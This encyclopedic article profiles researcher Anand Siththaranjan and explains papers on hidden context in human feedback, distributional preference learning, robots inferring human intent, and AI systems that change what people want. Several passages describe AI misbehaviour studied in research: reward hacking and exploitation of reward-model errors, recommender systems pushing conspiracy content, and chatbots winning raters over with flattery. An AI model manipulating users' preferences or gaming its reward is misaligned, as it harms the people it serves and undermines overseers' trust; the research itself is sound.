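# Anand Siththaranjan: career and research in preference learning and game theory

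## Education, positions and collaborators

Anand Siththaranjan is a doctoral student in economics at Stanford University who researches game theory and preference learning. Siththaranjan studied computer science and engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, and has written, mostly with co-authors, about robot control, how AI systems learn from human judgements, communication, and organ exchange.

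Siththaranjan's CV lists 2025 as the start of the Stanford PhD and 2030 as its expected end. Siththaranjan's home page has an outdated description of a final-year Berkeley student who will join Stanford in the fall of 2025. The page lists research interests in pure and applied game theory, especially communication and market design. AI is not among these interests, but one of the page's four "selected papers" is about AI and human feedback.

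### The fields

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. For example, a driver choosing between two roads to work is in a game, because the shorter road is better only if not too many other drivers take it. Game theorists work out what people will do when each of them takes the others' choices into account, and whether the group would have wanted the outcome.

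Market design is the study of rules for allocating goods or matching people, including where nobody pays. It starts with a desired result and looks for rules that produce it. A city that assigns children to public schools, for example, asks parents to rank the schools and runs a procedure on the rankings. If the procedure is badly chosen, parents who lie about their first choice do better than honest ones. The subject is well recognized within economics. Ostrovsky and Pathak (2024), in *Working Group Report*, point to the 2012 Nobel Prize for work on matching markets and the 2020 prize for auction theory.

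Preference learning uses people's choices between options to estimate how much they value each one. If a friend usually picks the Thai restaurant over the pizzeria, and the pizzeria over the burger bar, it is easy to guess how the friend would rate all three, and roughly how far apart the ratings would be, without asking.

AI developers do the same thing on a large scale. They show people pairs of outputs from an AI system, such as two answers to one question, and record which one each person prefers. They use these records to train a reward model, which scores outputs to predict which ones people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains an AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This is like a head chef who has no time to taste everything a trainee cooks, and so leaves the scoring to an assistant who has learned the chef's tastes by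 watching. If the assistant has misread those tastes, the trainee will thoroughly learn the same mistakes.

Preference learning and market design both use people's choices or reports as data, and much in both fields depends on what those choices actually reveal.

### Berkeley

Siththaranjan studied computer science at Berkeley from 2017 to 2021 and graduated with highest distinction. The undergraduate honours on the CV include the Arthur M. Hopkin Award for Electrical Engineering, the Edward Frank Kraft Award and a summer research fellowship.

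Siththaranjan began a PhD in electrical engineering and computer sciences at the same university in 2021, advised by Claire Tomlin and Stuart Russell. Tomlin is a control theorist. *Claire Tomlin*, a profile by the University of California research institute CITRIS, describes work on hybrid systems (systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, like an aircraft changing flight mode), tools for air traffic and unmanned aircraft, and "safe learning", which combines machine learning with methods from control theory. Russell works on AI in general. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People*, Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, is used at more than 1,300 universities, and Russell's current concerns include autonomous weapons and the long-term relation of AI to humanity. Siththaranjan lists affiliations with the center,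 which is a Berkeley research group on AI safety, Tomlin's Hybrid Systems Lab, and the wider Berkeley AI Research group, which also gave Siththaranjan its Ignition Award.

The CV lists a second graduate degree, an MS in mathematics. Siththaranjan's older web CV instead lists a master's in electrical engineering and computer sciences, begun in 2021, so the plan seems to have changed.

It is unclear whether Berkeley has awarded either degree. The CV marks both "2025 (expected)". Siththaranjan's older résumé gave May 2026 as the expected date for the doctorate, so the date was later moved up to 2025, the year of the Stanford start. Dong (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Performant Generative AI Inference*, a Carnegie Mellon thesis dated April 2026, thanks "Dr. Anand Siththaranjan" in its acknowledgements. The doctorate was therefore probably finished by then, but an acknowledgement in someone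 else's thesis is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether the master's was awarded.

Siththaranjan's control work with Tomlin includes a paper written with Tyler Westenbroek, Mohsin Sarwari and Shankar Sastry, all at Berkeley. *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (Westenbroek et al., 2022) examines how the choice of cost function affects the computation needed to find a stabilising controller. A cost function is a running penalty that the controller tries to keep low, in this case ‖h(x)‖² + ε‖u‖², where h(x) stands for the quantities the engineer wants to drive to zero, u for the control effort, and ε for how heavily effort counts. Many controllers find the course with the lowest total penalty over a fixed stretch of time ahead (the horizon), carry out the first piece, and then plan again; longer horizons require more computation. Whether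 a short horizon is enough depends on what the rest of the system does while the controller holds the penalised quantities at zero. If the rest settles down quickly by itself, then for any horizon, however short, a small enough ε gives a stable system. If the rest runs away, as a broom does when the person balancing it only tries to keep their hand still, the necessary horizon grows without limit as ε shrinks. For a class of such systems that are also unstable with no control at all, the paper proves that stability requires a minimum horizon, whatever the value of ε. The theorems assume a good deal about the system's structure and cover idealised planning methods, not reinforcement learning, which the researchers tested separately in what they called preliminary investigations, using a simulated robot arm with a flexible joint and no friction. When they penalised the angle of the arm, the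 algorithm quickly learned to stabilise it for small values of ε. When they penalised the angle of the motor instead, it struggled at every value they tried.

A cost function is a reward with the sign reversed, so the paper is already about choosing an objective for a machine. The objective it studies sounds reasonable but makes the machine's task much harder. Unlike in the later work on human feedback, the engineer writes the objective down.

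### Positions

Siththaranjan joined Tomlin's lab as a research assistant in the summer of 2020, before starting the doctorate. The job was to build a contingency planner, a program that keeps a safe fallback ready, for robots working near people. The planner used Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, which computes all the states a system could reach, and Siththaranjan implemented it for models that predict human movement. Siththaranjan's first published paper, in 2021, was on the same subject and dealt with models that adapt as they observe people. Siththaranjan also worked twice as a reader, Berkeley's term for a student who helps with a course. The first position, in late 2019, was for an optimisation class of more than 300 students and included grading. The second, in late 2020, was for a graduate class on convex and robust optimisation.

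Siththaranjan moved towards research on human feedback in the summer of 2022, as a fellow at PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. Siththaranjan worked there with Dylan Hadfield-Menell on the limitations of learning rewards from human feedback. That year 121 people applied and 20 became fellows, most of them from fields like philosophy, neuroscience and physics. The fellows shared 14 mentors and spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk, followed by twelve weeks on research.

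In their review of that summer, the organisers said they thought 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress, but that too little of it had been written up for others to read by the end of the fellowship. They suspected that academic incentives were partly to blame, since fellows held out for papers when a forum post would have been quicker. They did not discuss individual projects, but Siththaranjan's work with Hadfield-Menell seems to have taken the slower route. Their paper on hidden context in human feedback, with Cassidy Laidlaw as the third co-author, came out as a preprint in 2023 and at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

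In the summer of 2023, Siththaranjan was a research intern under Gillian Hadfield at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. The CV lists the subject as "the theory of normative infrastructure and game-theoretic models of legal orders". Normative infrastructure is, roughly, whatever a community relies on to decide which conduct is acceptable and to enforce those decisions, including courts and gossip. Game theory suits this subject because enforcement often depends on what people expect others to do. For example, a shopkeeper is more likely to refuse to serve a known cheat if they expect other shopkeepers to refuse too.

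Siththaranjan's remaining research post is empirical. Since February 2023, Siththaranjan has worked for Manisha Padi at Berkeley's law school, studying how mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments on home loans, deal with borrowers in distress. The CV gives no end date for the post, but it lists a related project in progress with Padi and Arka Bandyopadhyay on bargaining with such borrowers.

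Before starting a degree in economics, Siththaranjan was a teaching assistant to Federico Echenique for Algorithmic Economics in the spring terms of 2024 and 2025. Berkeley runs the course jointly in economics and computer science. It covers ways of allocating objects with and without lotteries, fair division, optimal auctions, and Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms, in which each participant pays for the loss that their presence causes to everyone else. When a single item is for sale, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders gain nothing by bidding less than the item is worth to them.

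The last of Siththaranjan's Berkeley appointments is a fellowship at the university's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. The center began work in 2022 to involve the public in questions about the ethical and social effects of science, according to the Kavli Foundation's *Bioethicist Jodi Halpern Joins Computer Scientist Stuart Russell as Co-Director*. Russell, one of Siththaranjan's two doctoral advisors, was its first faculty director. Siththaranjan's CV lists the fellowship under honours and does not describe a particular project.

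### Co-authors

Siththaranjan's co-authors fall into groups that overlap very little. On the engineering side, Tomlin co-authored the 2021 and 2022 papers and several unfinished ones. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist who works on human-robot interaction, co-authored the 2021 paper and, with Russell, a 2024 paper on preferences that change. The economics co-authors include Yuichiro Kamada on communication and Haluk Ergin on kidney exchange. The CV lists no co-author for two working papers on organ exchange.

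Hadfield-Menell and Laidlaw co-authored the hidden-context paper with Siththaranjan, but neither is Siththaranjan's supervisor or student. The CV lists only Tomlin and Russell as doctoral advisors. Hadfield-Menell is on the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and, according to *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, a profile by the research funder Schmidt Sciences, runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group there. The group studies how to get one agent to behave consistently with the goals of another agent or a group of agents. Laidlaw is a machine-learning researcher with a longer record in AI safety than Siththaranjan has. The papers listed under *Laidlaw, Cassidy* in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, include work on reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and on assistance games, where an AI system has to help a person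 whose goal it has not been given. Russell and Dragan co-authored the assistance-game papers.

The CV omits one publication, a 2023 survey of the open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF, which is listed on the *Anand Siththaranjan* page of dblp, a computer-science bibliography. The survey has 32 authors, with Stephen Casper first, Siththaranjan twentieth and Hadfield-Menell last, so it is poor evidence of Siththaranjan's own views on RLHF. The three-author paper on hidden context is a much better guide to them.

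## Hidden context in human feedback

A reward model gives each output one score, but the people whose choices train it often disagree, and it usually receives no information about why. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan and Laidlaw, who contributed equally, and Hadfield-Menell worked out what the scores mean when this happens. The paper's central term, hidden context, means anything that affects a person's feedback but is not included in the reward model's input.

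The definition takes in four problems that researchers had mostly studied separately. Under partial observability, the person knows something that the AI system does not, such as what month it is. Developers with several objectives may ask some raters which answer is more helpful and others which is less harmful, then pool the results without recording which question each rater answered. Annotators also differ in their tastes and circumstances, and their votes usually enter the dataset anonymously. And people choose irrationally or carelessly, which the definition treats as one more unrecorded influence. (Preferences that change over time are the subject of a later paper.)

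Disagreement of this sort is common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, leaving out cases where everyone saw at most a slight difference. In a hand-checked sample, most of the disagreements came from ambiguous requests or matters of taste, such as how long an answer should be, and relatively few came from errors. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarises the 32-author survey of RLHF's limitations as covering the difficulty of representing diverse values with a single reward, along with reward hacking and other problems.

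### The Borda count theorem

Standard preference learning assumes the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which each option a has a single utility u(a) and a person chooses a over b with probability

P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

Two equally good options each win half the time, and an option one unit better wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

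With hidden context z, the utility is really u(a, z), and the data show only how often a beats b across all the contexts. Call that share p(a, b). The Borda count of an option is its average share against all N options, with a tie against itself:

BC(a) = (1/N) Σ p(a, b), summed over every option b.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank the options exactly as their Borda counts do. This is because, at the best fit, the average win rate the model predicts for an option must match its average win rate in the data, which is its Borda count. The predicted rate rises with the option's score, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

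The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a scoring function that can give any option any score. Real reward models don't fully meet these conditions. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey several departures that matter. Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before training, which produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. If the scoring function is restricted, a reward model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Because a Borda count averages over the options in the set, adding many rewordings of one answer can shift the scores of the others.

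Halpern and colleagues trace the key identity behind the 2023 theorem to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, and they describe the theorem as a restatement for RLHF. Siththaranjan and colleagues also cite similar earlier results, which did not consider hidden context. Their contribution was to show what the result means for human feedback, and later researchers have built on it. For example, *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the theorem as a step in its proofs about learning safe behaviour from a crowd.

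### What the ranking loses

The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers, most of whom are well off, whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with utilities chosen for illustration, that 20% of students gain 10 from the information, 80% lose 1 because it wastes their time, and leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. The expected utility of including it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so students are better off with it on average. But only 20% prefer it, so its fitted score is lower than the score for leaving it out by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and RLHF would train the chatbot to leave it out. The gap would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000, because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not by how much.

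Borda count can also go against the majority. In another of the paper's examples, 60% of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. Option a has the highest expected utility (6, against 2.8 for b and 2 for c) and beats each rival with 60% of the vote. Yet b has the highest Borda count, 0.60 to a's 0.57, because 90% of people prefer b to c, while only 60% prefer a to c. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a similar failure with questions in place of voters: the strategy with the highest total utility loses on Borda count because it is never the best on any single question.

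Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an option with the option's percentile in that person's ranking and averages the percentiles. This gives strong feelings less weight than expected utility does. Siththaranjan and colleagues see this as partly a defect, because it hurts the low-income students, but they also say that a system that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

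The two rankings agree if hidden context behaves like ordinary noise, meaning that it adds an independent random amount to each option's average utility, drawn from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution. That isn't true in the college example, because income greatly affects the value of including the grant information but doesn't affect the value of omitting it.

No algorithm can always rank options by expected utility from comparison data alone. Suppose option a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, option b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its expected utility is 1. In another, b is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the other half, so its expected utility is −1. Half of each population prefers b to a, so the comparison data are identical, and any method that ranks the options correctly for one population ranks them incorrectly for the other.

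That proof assumes that people always pick whatever is better for them. Real people choose less consistently when they are nearly indifferent, so their choices reveal something about how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this helps. They give each user a personal Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which a parameter β sets how closely choices follow utilities, and compare the best achievable average utility with what a method delivers. If each user supplies one comparison, every method falls short by a factor of at least about β/2 in the worst case. For Borda count, the worst-case factor is at least about β and at most of the order of β². RLHF in practice also keeps the trained system close to the original one, and under that constraint its worst-case factor can grow exponentially in β. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks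 for a system whose outputs would win, on average, at least half the votes in head-to-head comparisons with any rival's. Its worst-case factor is about β/2 with or without the constraint. These bounds cover only worst cases, so they don't show how much utility a typical chatbot loses.

Recording who gave which answer would help more directly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) confirms that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal average utility, but finds that even a little data about the annotators can improve results significantly.

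### Incentives to misreport

Since preference learning acts like a voting rule, annotators can try to change the result by misreporting their preferences. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. If options are scored by pairwise wins, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first although three of the five people like blue best. If two of the blue supporters pretend to like red least, red drops to 5 and blue wins with 6.

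Siththaranjan and colleagues took this weakness from voting theory and did not test whether annotators exploit it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse the problem for two newer variants of RLHF designed for diverse annotators. Neither is strategy-proof, meaning that an annotator can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In one variant, a single annotator can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody actually cares about. But with k annotators, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, because it must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options. They propose a method that takes a median across annotators and is approximately strategy-proof under extra assumptions.

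Developers could also choose a different voting rule. An appendix to the 2023 paper shows that the shares p(a, b) are enough to compute the Copeland rule as well as Borda count, but not any other rule that awards points by position in each voter's ranking. *Differential Voting* (2026) gives a training loss that approximates the Copeland rule. *Jackpot!* recommends maximal lotteries, the voting rule behind Nash learning. This rule would choose blue in the example above.

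### Distributional preference learning

Distributional preference learning (DPL), the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each option a distribution of possible scores. The mean-and-variance variant uses a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). When someone prefers a to b, the training loss is

−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The quantity inside the logarithm is the probability that a random draw from a's distribution exceeds one from b's. The categorical variant spreads probability over evenly spaced scores, ten of them in the experiments, and its loss again uses the probability that a's draw beats b's, with ties counting half.

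Single votes can reveal a spread of scores because a divisive response sometimes loses to poor responses and sometimes beats good ones, which is hard to fit with one score per response. The spread represents disagreement, not a shortage of data, so collecting more comparisons won't necessarily shrink it.

To summarise how much hidden context a dataset contains, the paper uses

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²]),

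taken over all the options. A value of 1 means that the options themselves account for all the variation in scores, and lower values attribute more of it to hidden context. The distributions also make it possible to rank options cautiously, by a low quantile instead of the mean. The paper uses the 0.01 quantile, which for a normal distribution is about μ − 2.33σ. A response with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 then scores −0.33, and loses to a response with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.2, which scores 1.03.

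A first test used artificial data in which each option was a number a between 0 and 1. Options up to 0.8 had utility a, while those above 0.8 had utility 2a or 0, depending on a hidden coin flip. Every option's expected utility was therefore a, but the Borda count dropped from 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8. The scores from standard preference learning closely followed the Borda count, and DPL correctly assigned high variance to options above 0.8.

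The main test used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people compared chatbot responses for either helpfulness or harmlessness. Pooling the two sets did not by itself hide the objective, because the requests in the harmlessness set were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and a reward model could use them to identify the objective. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite objective. GPT-3.5 and the original annotators agreed 63% of the time when judging by the same objective. The hidden context in this test is thus partly artificial, and stronger than in the original dataset.

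The reward models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The researchers ran them on 187 pairs of existing chatbot responses to jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. For harmless requests, they also measured how often each reward model agreed with human annotators about which of two responses was more helpful.

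| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, lower quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
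| Categorical DPL, lower quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

DPL on its own made the problem worse, and the whole improvement came from using the lower quantile. With this method, the categorical variant scored the harmful response higher in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 under standard training, but helpfulness accuracy fell by two percentage points.

The r² measure was also lower on the combined data, as expected. For the mean-and-variance variant, it was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the combined data. For the categorical variant, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because a value of 0.53 can indicate mixed objectives under one variant and a single objective under the other, r² is useful for comparing datasets under the same variant but not as an absolute measure.

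These experiments all tested reward models, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with them. This gap matters because reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring outputs and tends to find a reward model's mistakes, including ones that 187 fixed pairs would never reveal.

### The independence assumption

DPL's loss draws the scores of a and b independently, but the same annotator judges both in the same context. Suppose half the annotators are generous and value a at 6 and b at 5, while the other half are strict and value them at −4 and −5. Everyone prefers a. But independent draws pair a strict score for a with a generous score for b a quarter of the time, so the true distributions would predict that a wins only 75% of comparisons. DPL therefore has to learn the wrong distributions to fit the comparisons, even with unlimited data.

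Zhang and colleagues noticed this and added a correlation term, which they estimated from how often annotators called a pair a tie. They also retested the original mean-and-variance loss on real disagreements. A model trained with that loss picked the response annotators preferred only 53% and 57% of the time on the two datasets, compared with 65% and 68% for a standard reward model trained on the same votes. It was better at spotting divisive pairs, scoring 0.55 and 0.57 compared with the standard model's 0.44 and 0.49, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Their version matched the standard model's accuracy and detected disagreement better than the original loss. But it also learned from ties and from how strongly people preferred a response, so it is unclear how much the correlation term helped.

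Pairwise data can't determine the correlation either, as Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove for normally distributed utilities in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. If all options have the same average utility, people's choices split evenly on every pair, whatever the correlations are. Asking people to pick the best of three options is enough to recover the correlations, up to some unavoidable ambiguities. For example, adding the same amount to a person's utility for every option changes none of their choices.

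That ambiguity is a problem for the lower-quantile rule. In the college example, the worst outcome is −1 with the grant information and 0 without it, so a cautious rule leaves the information out, just as standard preference learning does. Subtracting 10 from both of the low-income students' values gives them 0 with the information and −10 without it. This changes nobody's choices, and including the information is still better by 1.2 on average. But the worst outcome now comes from leaving the information out, so the same rule includes it. Even when the true distributions are known, the cautious choice depends on where each person's zero is, which can't be determined from choices alone.

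Judging responses one at a time against a fixed standard could supply some of the missing information. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) add two labels to each response, recording whether it meets a low standard and whether it meets a high one. They do this to resolve a different ambiguity, which is that the mean-and-variance loss stays the same when a constant is added to every mean, or when all the means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same positive number. Neither change affects r² or the order of the lower quantiles, so this ambiguity matters little for the uses Siththaranjan and colleagues had in mind.

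Fang and colleagues also ran the missing test by training small language models against their reward models. Quality fell quickly during training with the plain mean-and-variance version, as the language model learned to exploit the reward model's errors, but stayed high with the two extra labels. When they instead used the anchored reward model to pick the best of several responses, lower quantiles gave better picks, which supports the cautious rule. A larger reward model, not people, judged quality in these tests. The extra labels came from strong outside models that the plain version never learned from, which may account for part of the gain.

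## People who adapt and preferences that change

The work on hidden context treats each person's preferences as fixed and is about what their choices reveal. Three of Siththaranjan's other joint papers are about people over time. Their subjects range from robots that have a few seconds to predict what someone will do next to AI systems that can change what a person wants.

### How fast a robot can learn

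A self-driving car turning left across traffic has to predict whether an oncoming driver will go straight or turn. It can estimate the probability of each and update its estimates as the other car moves, but how long it takes to become confident depends on how the driver behaves. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) compute in advance the shortest and longest times a robot could take to learn what a person is doing.

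They treat the robot's learning as something that the person steers. Engineers usually describe a moving car by its state, such as position and heading, and its control, such as the steering. Here the state also includes the robot's current estimate of the person's aim, and the control is whatever the person does, since every action the robot observes shifts the estimate. With x for the person's position, u for their action and θ̂ for the estimate, the learning rule is

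new θ̂ = f(θ̂, x, u).

Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, which Siththaranjan had used in Tomlin's lab, can then be used to compute which estimates the robot could reach and how soon. The best case assumes that the person makes their aim as obvious as possible, and the worst case assumes that they hide it. The worst case would be far too pessimistic if the person could do anything, so the driving experiment allows only actions that have at least a 27% probability under the model for someone with that aim.

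In that test, a simulated car stayed safe against both possibilities up to a branching time and then committed to one prediction. The researchers set the branching time to the worst-case time for reaching 90% confidence. When the car started by giving the two possibilities equal odds, its average distance from its goal was 3.4 metres, and the smallest gap between the two cars averaged 0.55 metres. A car that never committed kept a slightly larger average gap, 0.73 metres, but was 6.9 metres from its goal. A car that committed after a third of a second had an average gap of −0.76 metres, so the cars typically collided. The standard deviation of the gap under the worst-case method was 0.77 metres, more than the average, so these figures don't show that it avoided every crash.

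The method can also find weaknesses in a robot's model. In a simulated bookshop, a robot assumed that a pedestrian was heading for the door, and the researchers computed how soon it could detect that this was wrong. The best-case time ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where the pedestrian started. It was longest in cramped corners, where the only way out is the same whether or not the person is going to the door. A robot that initially assumed people care mostly about avoiding obstacles needed about 4.7 seconds at best to learn that someone cared mostly about reaching a goal, while a less extreme starting estimate let it reach any other estimate within 2.2 seconds.

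All of this used simulated people and models with very few unknowns. The calculation gets much harder as the number of unknowns grows.

### Acting so that others learn

The same calculation produces the movements that reveal an aim fastest or conceal it longest. A walker whose goal is to the left can reveal it by veering left at once or conceal it by zigzagging. *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations* (Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2024) treats revealing an aim as a choice that has a downside.

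In their model, one player knows everybody's aims, and the others are uncertain about that player's aim, θ*. Each uncertain player acts as if their current estimate were correct. After every step they compare what the informed player did with what they expected, and adjust the estimate to reduce the difference. The informed player knows that they learn in this way and plans accordingly, keeping down the total over time of

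ρ₁ × (cost of the task) + ρ₂ × (error in the others' estimates).

For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the paper proves that the informed player can shrink the error by at least a fixed fraction at every step, provided that different aims call for different actions and the others don't adjust too abruptly. If the error fell by a fifth each time, for example, about a tenth would remain after ten steps. But this result sets ρ₁ to zero, so it ignores how the teaching affects the task.

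In a simulation of two robot arms lifting a pot, the informed arm exaggerated its movement towards one handle when ρ₂ was 100 times ρ₁, and the other arm went fairly directly to the opposite handle. When the informed arm did not account for the other's learning, the other arm headed for the middle of the pot and corrected itself at the last minute.

With ρ₂ at zero, the informed player teaches only when it helps with the task. Li and colleagues simulated a person and a robot carrying a table that started at an angle of about 35 degrees. The robot initially estimated that the person wanted an angle of about 6 degrees. When the person wanted 63 degrees, it was worth correcting the robot. When they wanted 17 degrees, the table was already close, and the robot's estimate improved more slowly than with a person who ignored the robot's learning. The person who accounted for that learning still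 did better overall, because they put their effort into moving the table.

The gains don't always go to everyone. In a simulated moon landing, both the human pilot and the autopilot did better, probably because their interests were so close. In a three-car convoy, Li and colleagues claim an improvement only for the driver who knew the target lane. Their theory also implies that an informed player who can demonstrate an aim can also mislead the others about it, and can sometimes gain by moving their correct estimate away from the truth, since they will respond to the mistake.

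The informed player has to know how the others learn and their initial beliefs, which is a lot to assume about real drivers. Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-aware Cost Estimation In Nonlinear General-sum Dynamic Games For Mutual Learning*, object to the more basic assumption that one side has complete information about the other. They argue that this assumption can lead to biased estimates and coordination failures, and study agents that learn about each other.

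### When an AI system changes what people want

In the robotics papers, a robot has to learn what a person wants but does nothing to change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts with a harder case. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow, and even less clear if the assistant changed her mind by reassuring her about her health. Siththaranjan is the third of the paper's five authors.

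The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP), has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The paper's dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ covers anything about the person that affects how they judge the system's actions, including beliefs and moods, and each one has its own reward function R_θ. The rule for change becomes

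T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

which is the probability that action a leads from state s and cognitive state θ to s′ and θ′. The system's actions can therefore change the judge as well as the world. A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is best according to every cognitive state that the person could reach.

In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and at each step an AI system can either show him some or do nothing. At first, he scores conspiracy content at −100 and its absence at 10. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores it at 100 and its absence at −100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original preferences.

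Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's scores, with each step scored by his preferences at the time. Over H steps, doing nothing scores 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, but the conspiracy theories score higher over three, by 100 to 30, and the gap grows with each further step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems have roughly this objective when developers use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time.

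They also prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and a predictable, one-way change between them. A system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the person's long-run average score afterward would be higher than the best the system could achieve without it.

Planning less far ahead is only a partial fix. A system that looks one step ahead would leave the original Bob alone, but it would also recommend clickbait, which gets a good reaction at first but later makes users trust the system's recommendations less. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. But longer horizons could also reward a system for encouraging addictive habits, which take time to form.

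### Whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement they use. They take another test case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. He would dislike the life if an AI system pushed him into it.

| Objective | Who judges each step | What happens to Bob | What happens to Derek |
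|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person before any influence | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Made a believer, over three or more steps | Left alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Made a believer | Pushed until the last step |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
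| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, with no influence allowed | Left alone | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, with no planning ahead | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, picked by the designer | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Left alone | Left alone |

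Using the preferences that people had before any influence can still be unsafe, even though a system seems to gain nothing by changing preferences that it will ignore. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and draw him back if he loses interest. Retraining may not help, since by then Bob will ask for more of the same. In Derek's case, the system makes him a poet because he once wanted to be one, but his later self scores every step at −10.

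The argument for using people's final preferences is that people often judge better in hindsight. But the system can then influence the preferences used to evaluate it. It would show Bob conspiracy theories even if it planned only one step ahead, because he would become a believer and, looking back, score that step at 100.

Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to ordinary RLHF for chatbots, in which annotators judge a response after reading it. A chatbot could do well by winning them over with flattery or by hiding information. The researchers point out that sycophancy in real chatbots fits this account, but it is weak evidence that chatbots learn to change preferences, because flattery can also win votes from people whose preferences it leaves unchanged.

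The natural shifts and constrained objectives have a different weakness. A system that follows them does not try to help people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway, though such help is much of the point of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

The researchers' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence if every version of the person would accept it. Write EU_θ(π) for the total score that cognitive state θ would expect from policy π. The policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if

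EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ.

Among these policies, ParetoUD picks one that the system can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The drawback is that a person's possible selves may agree on so little that, as in Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

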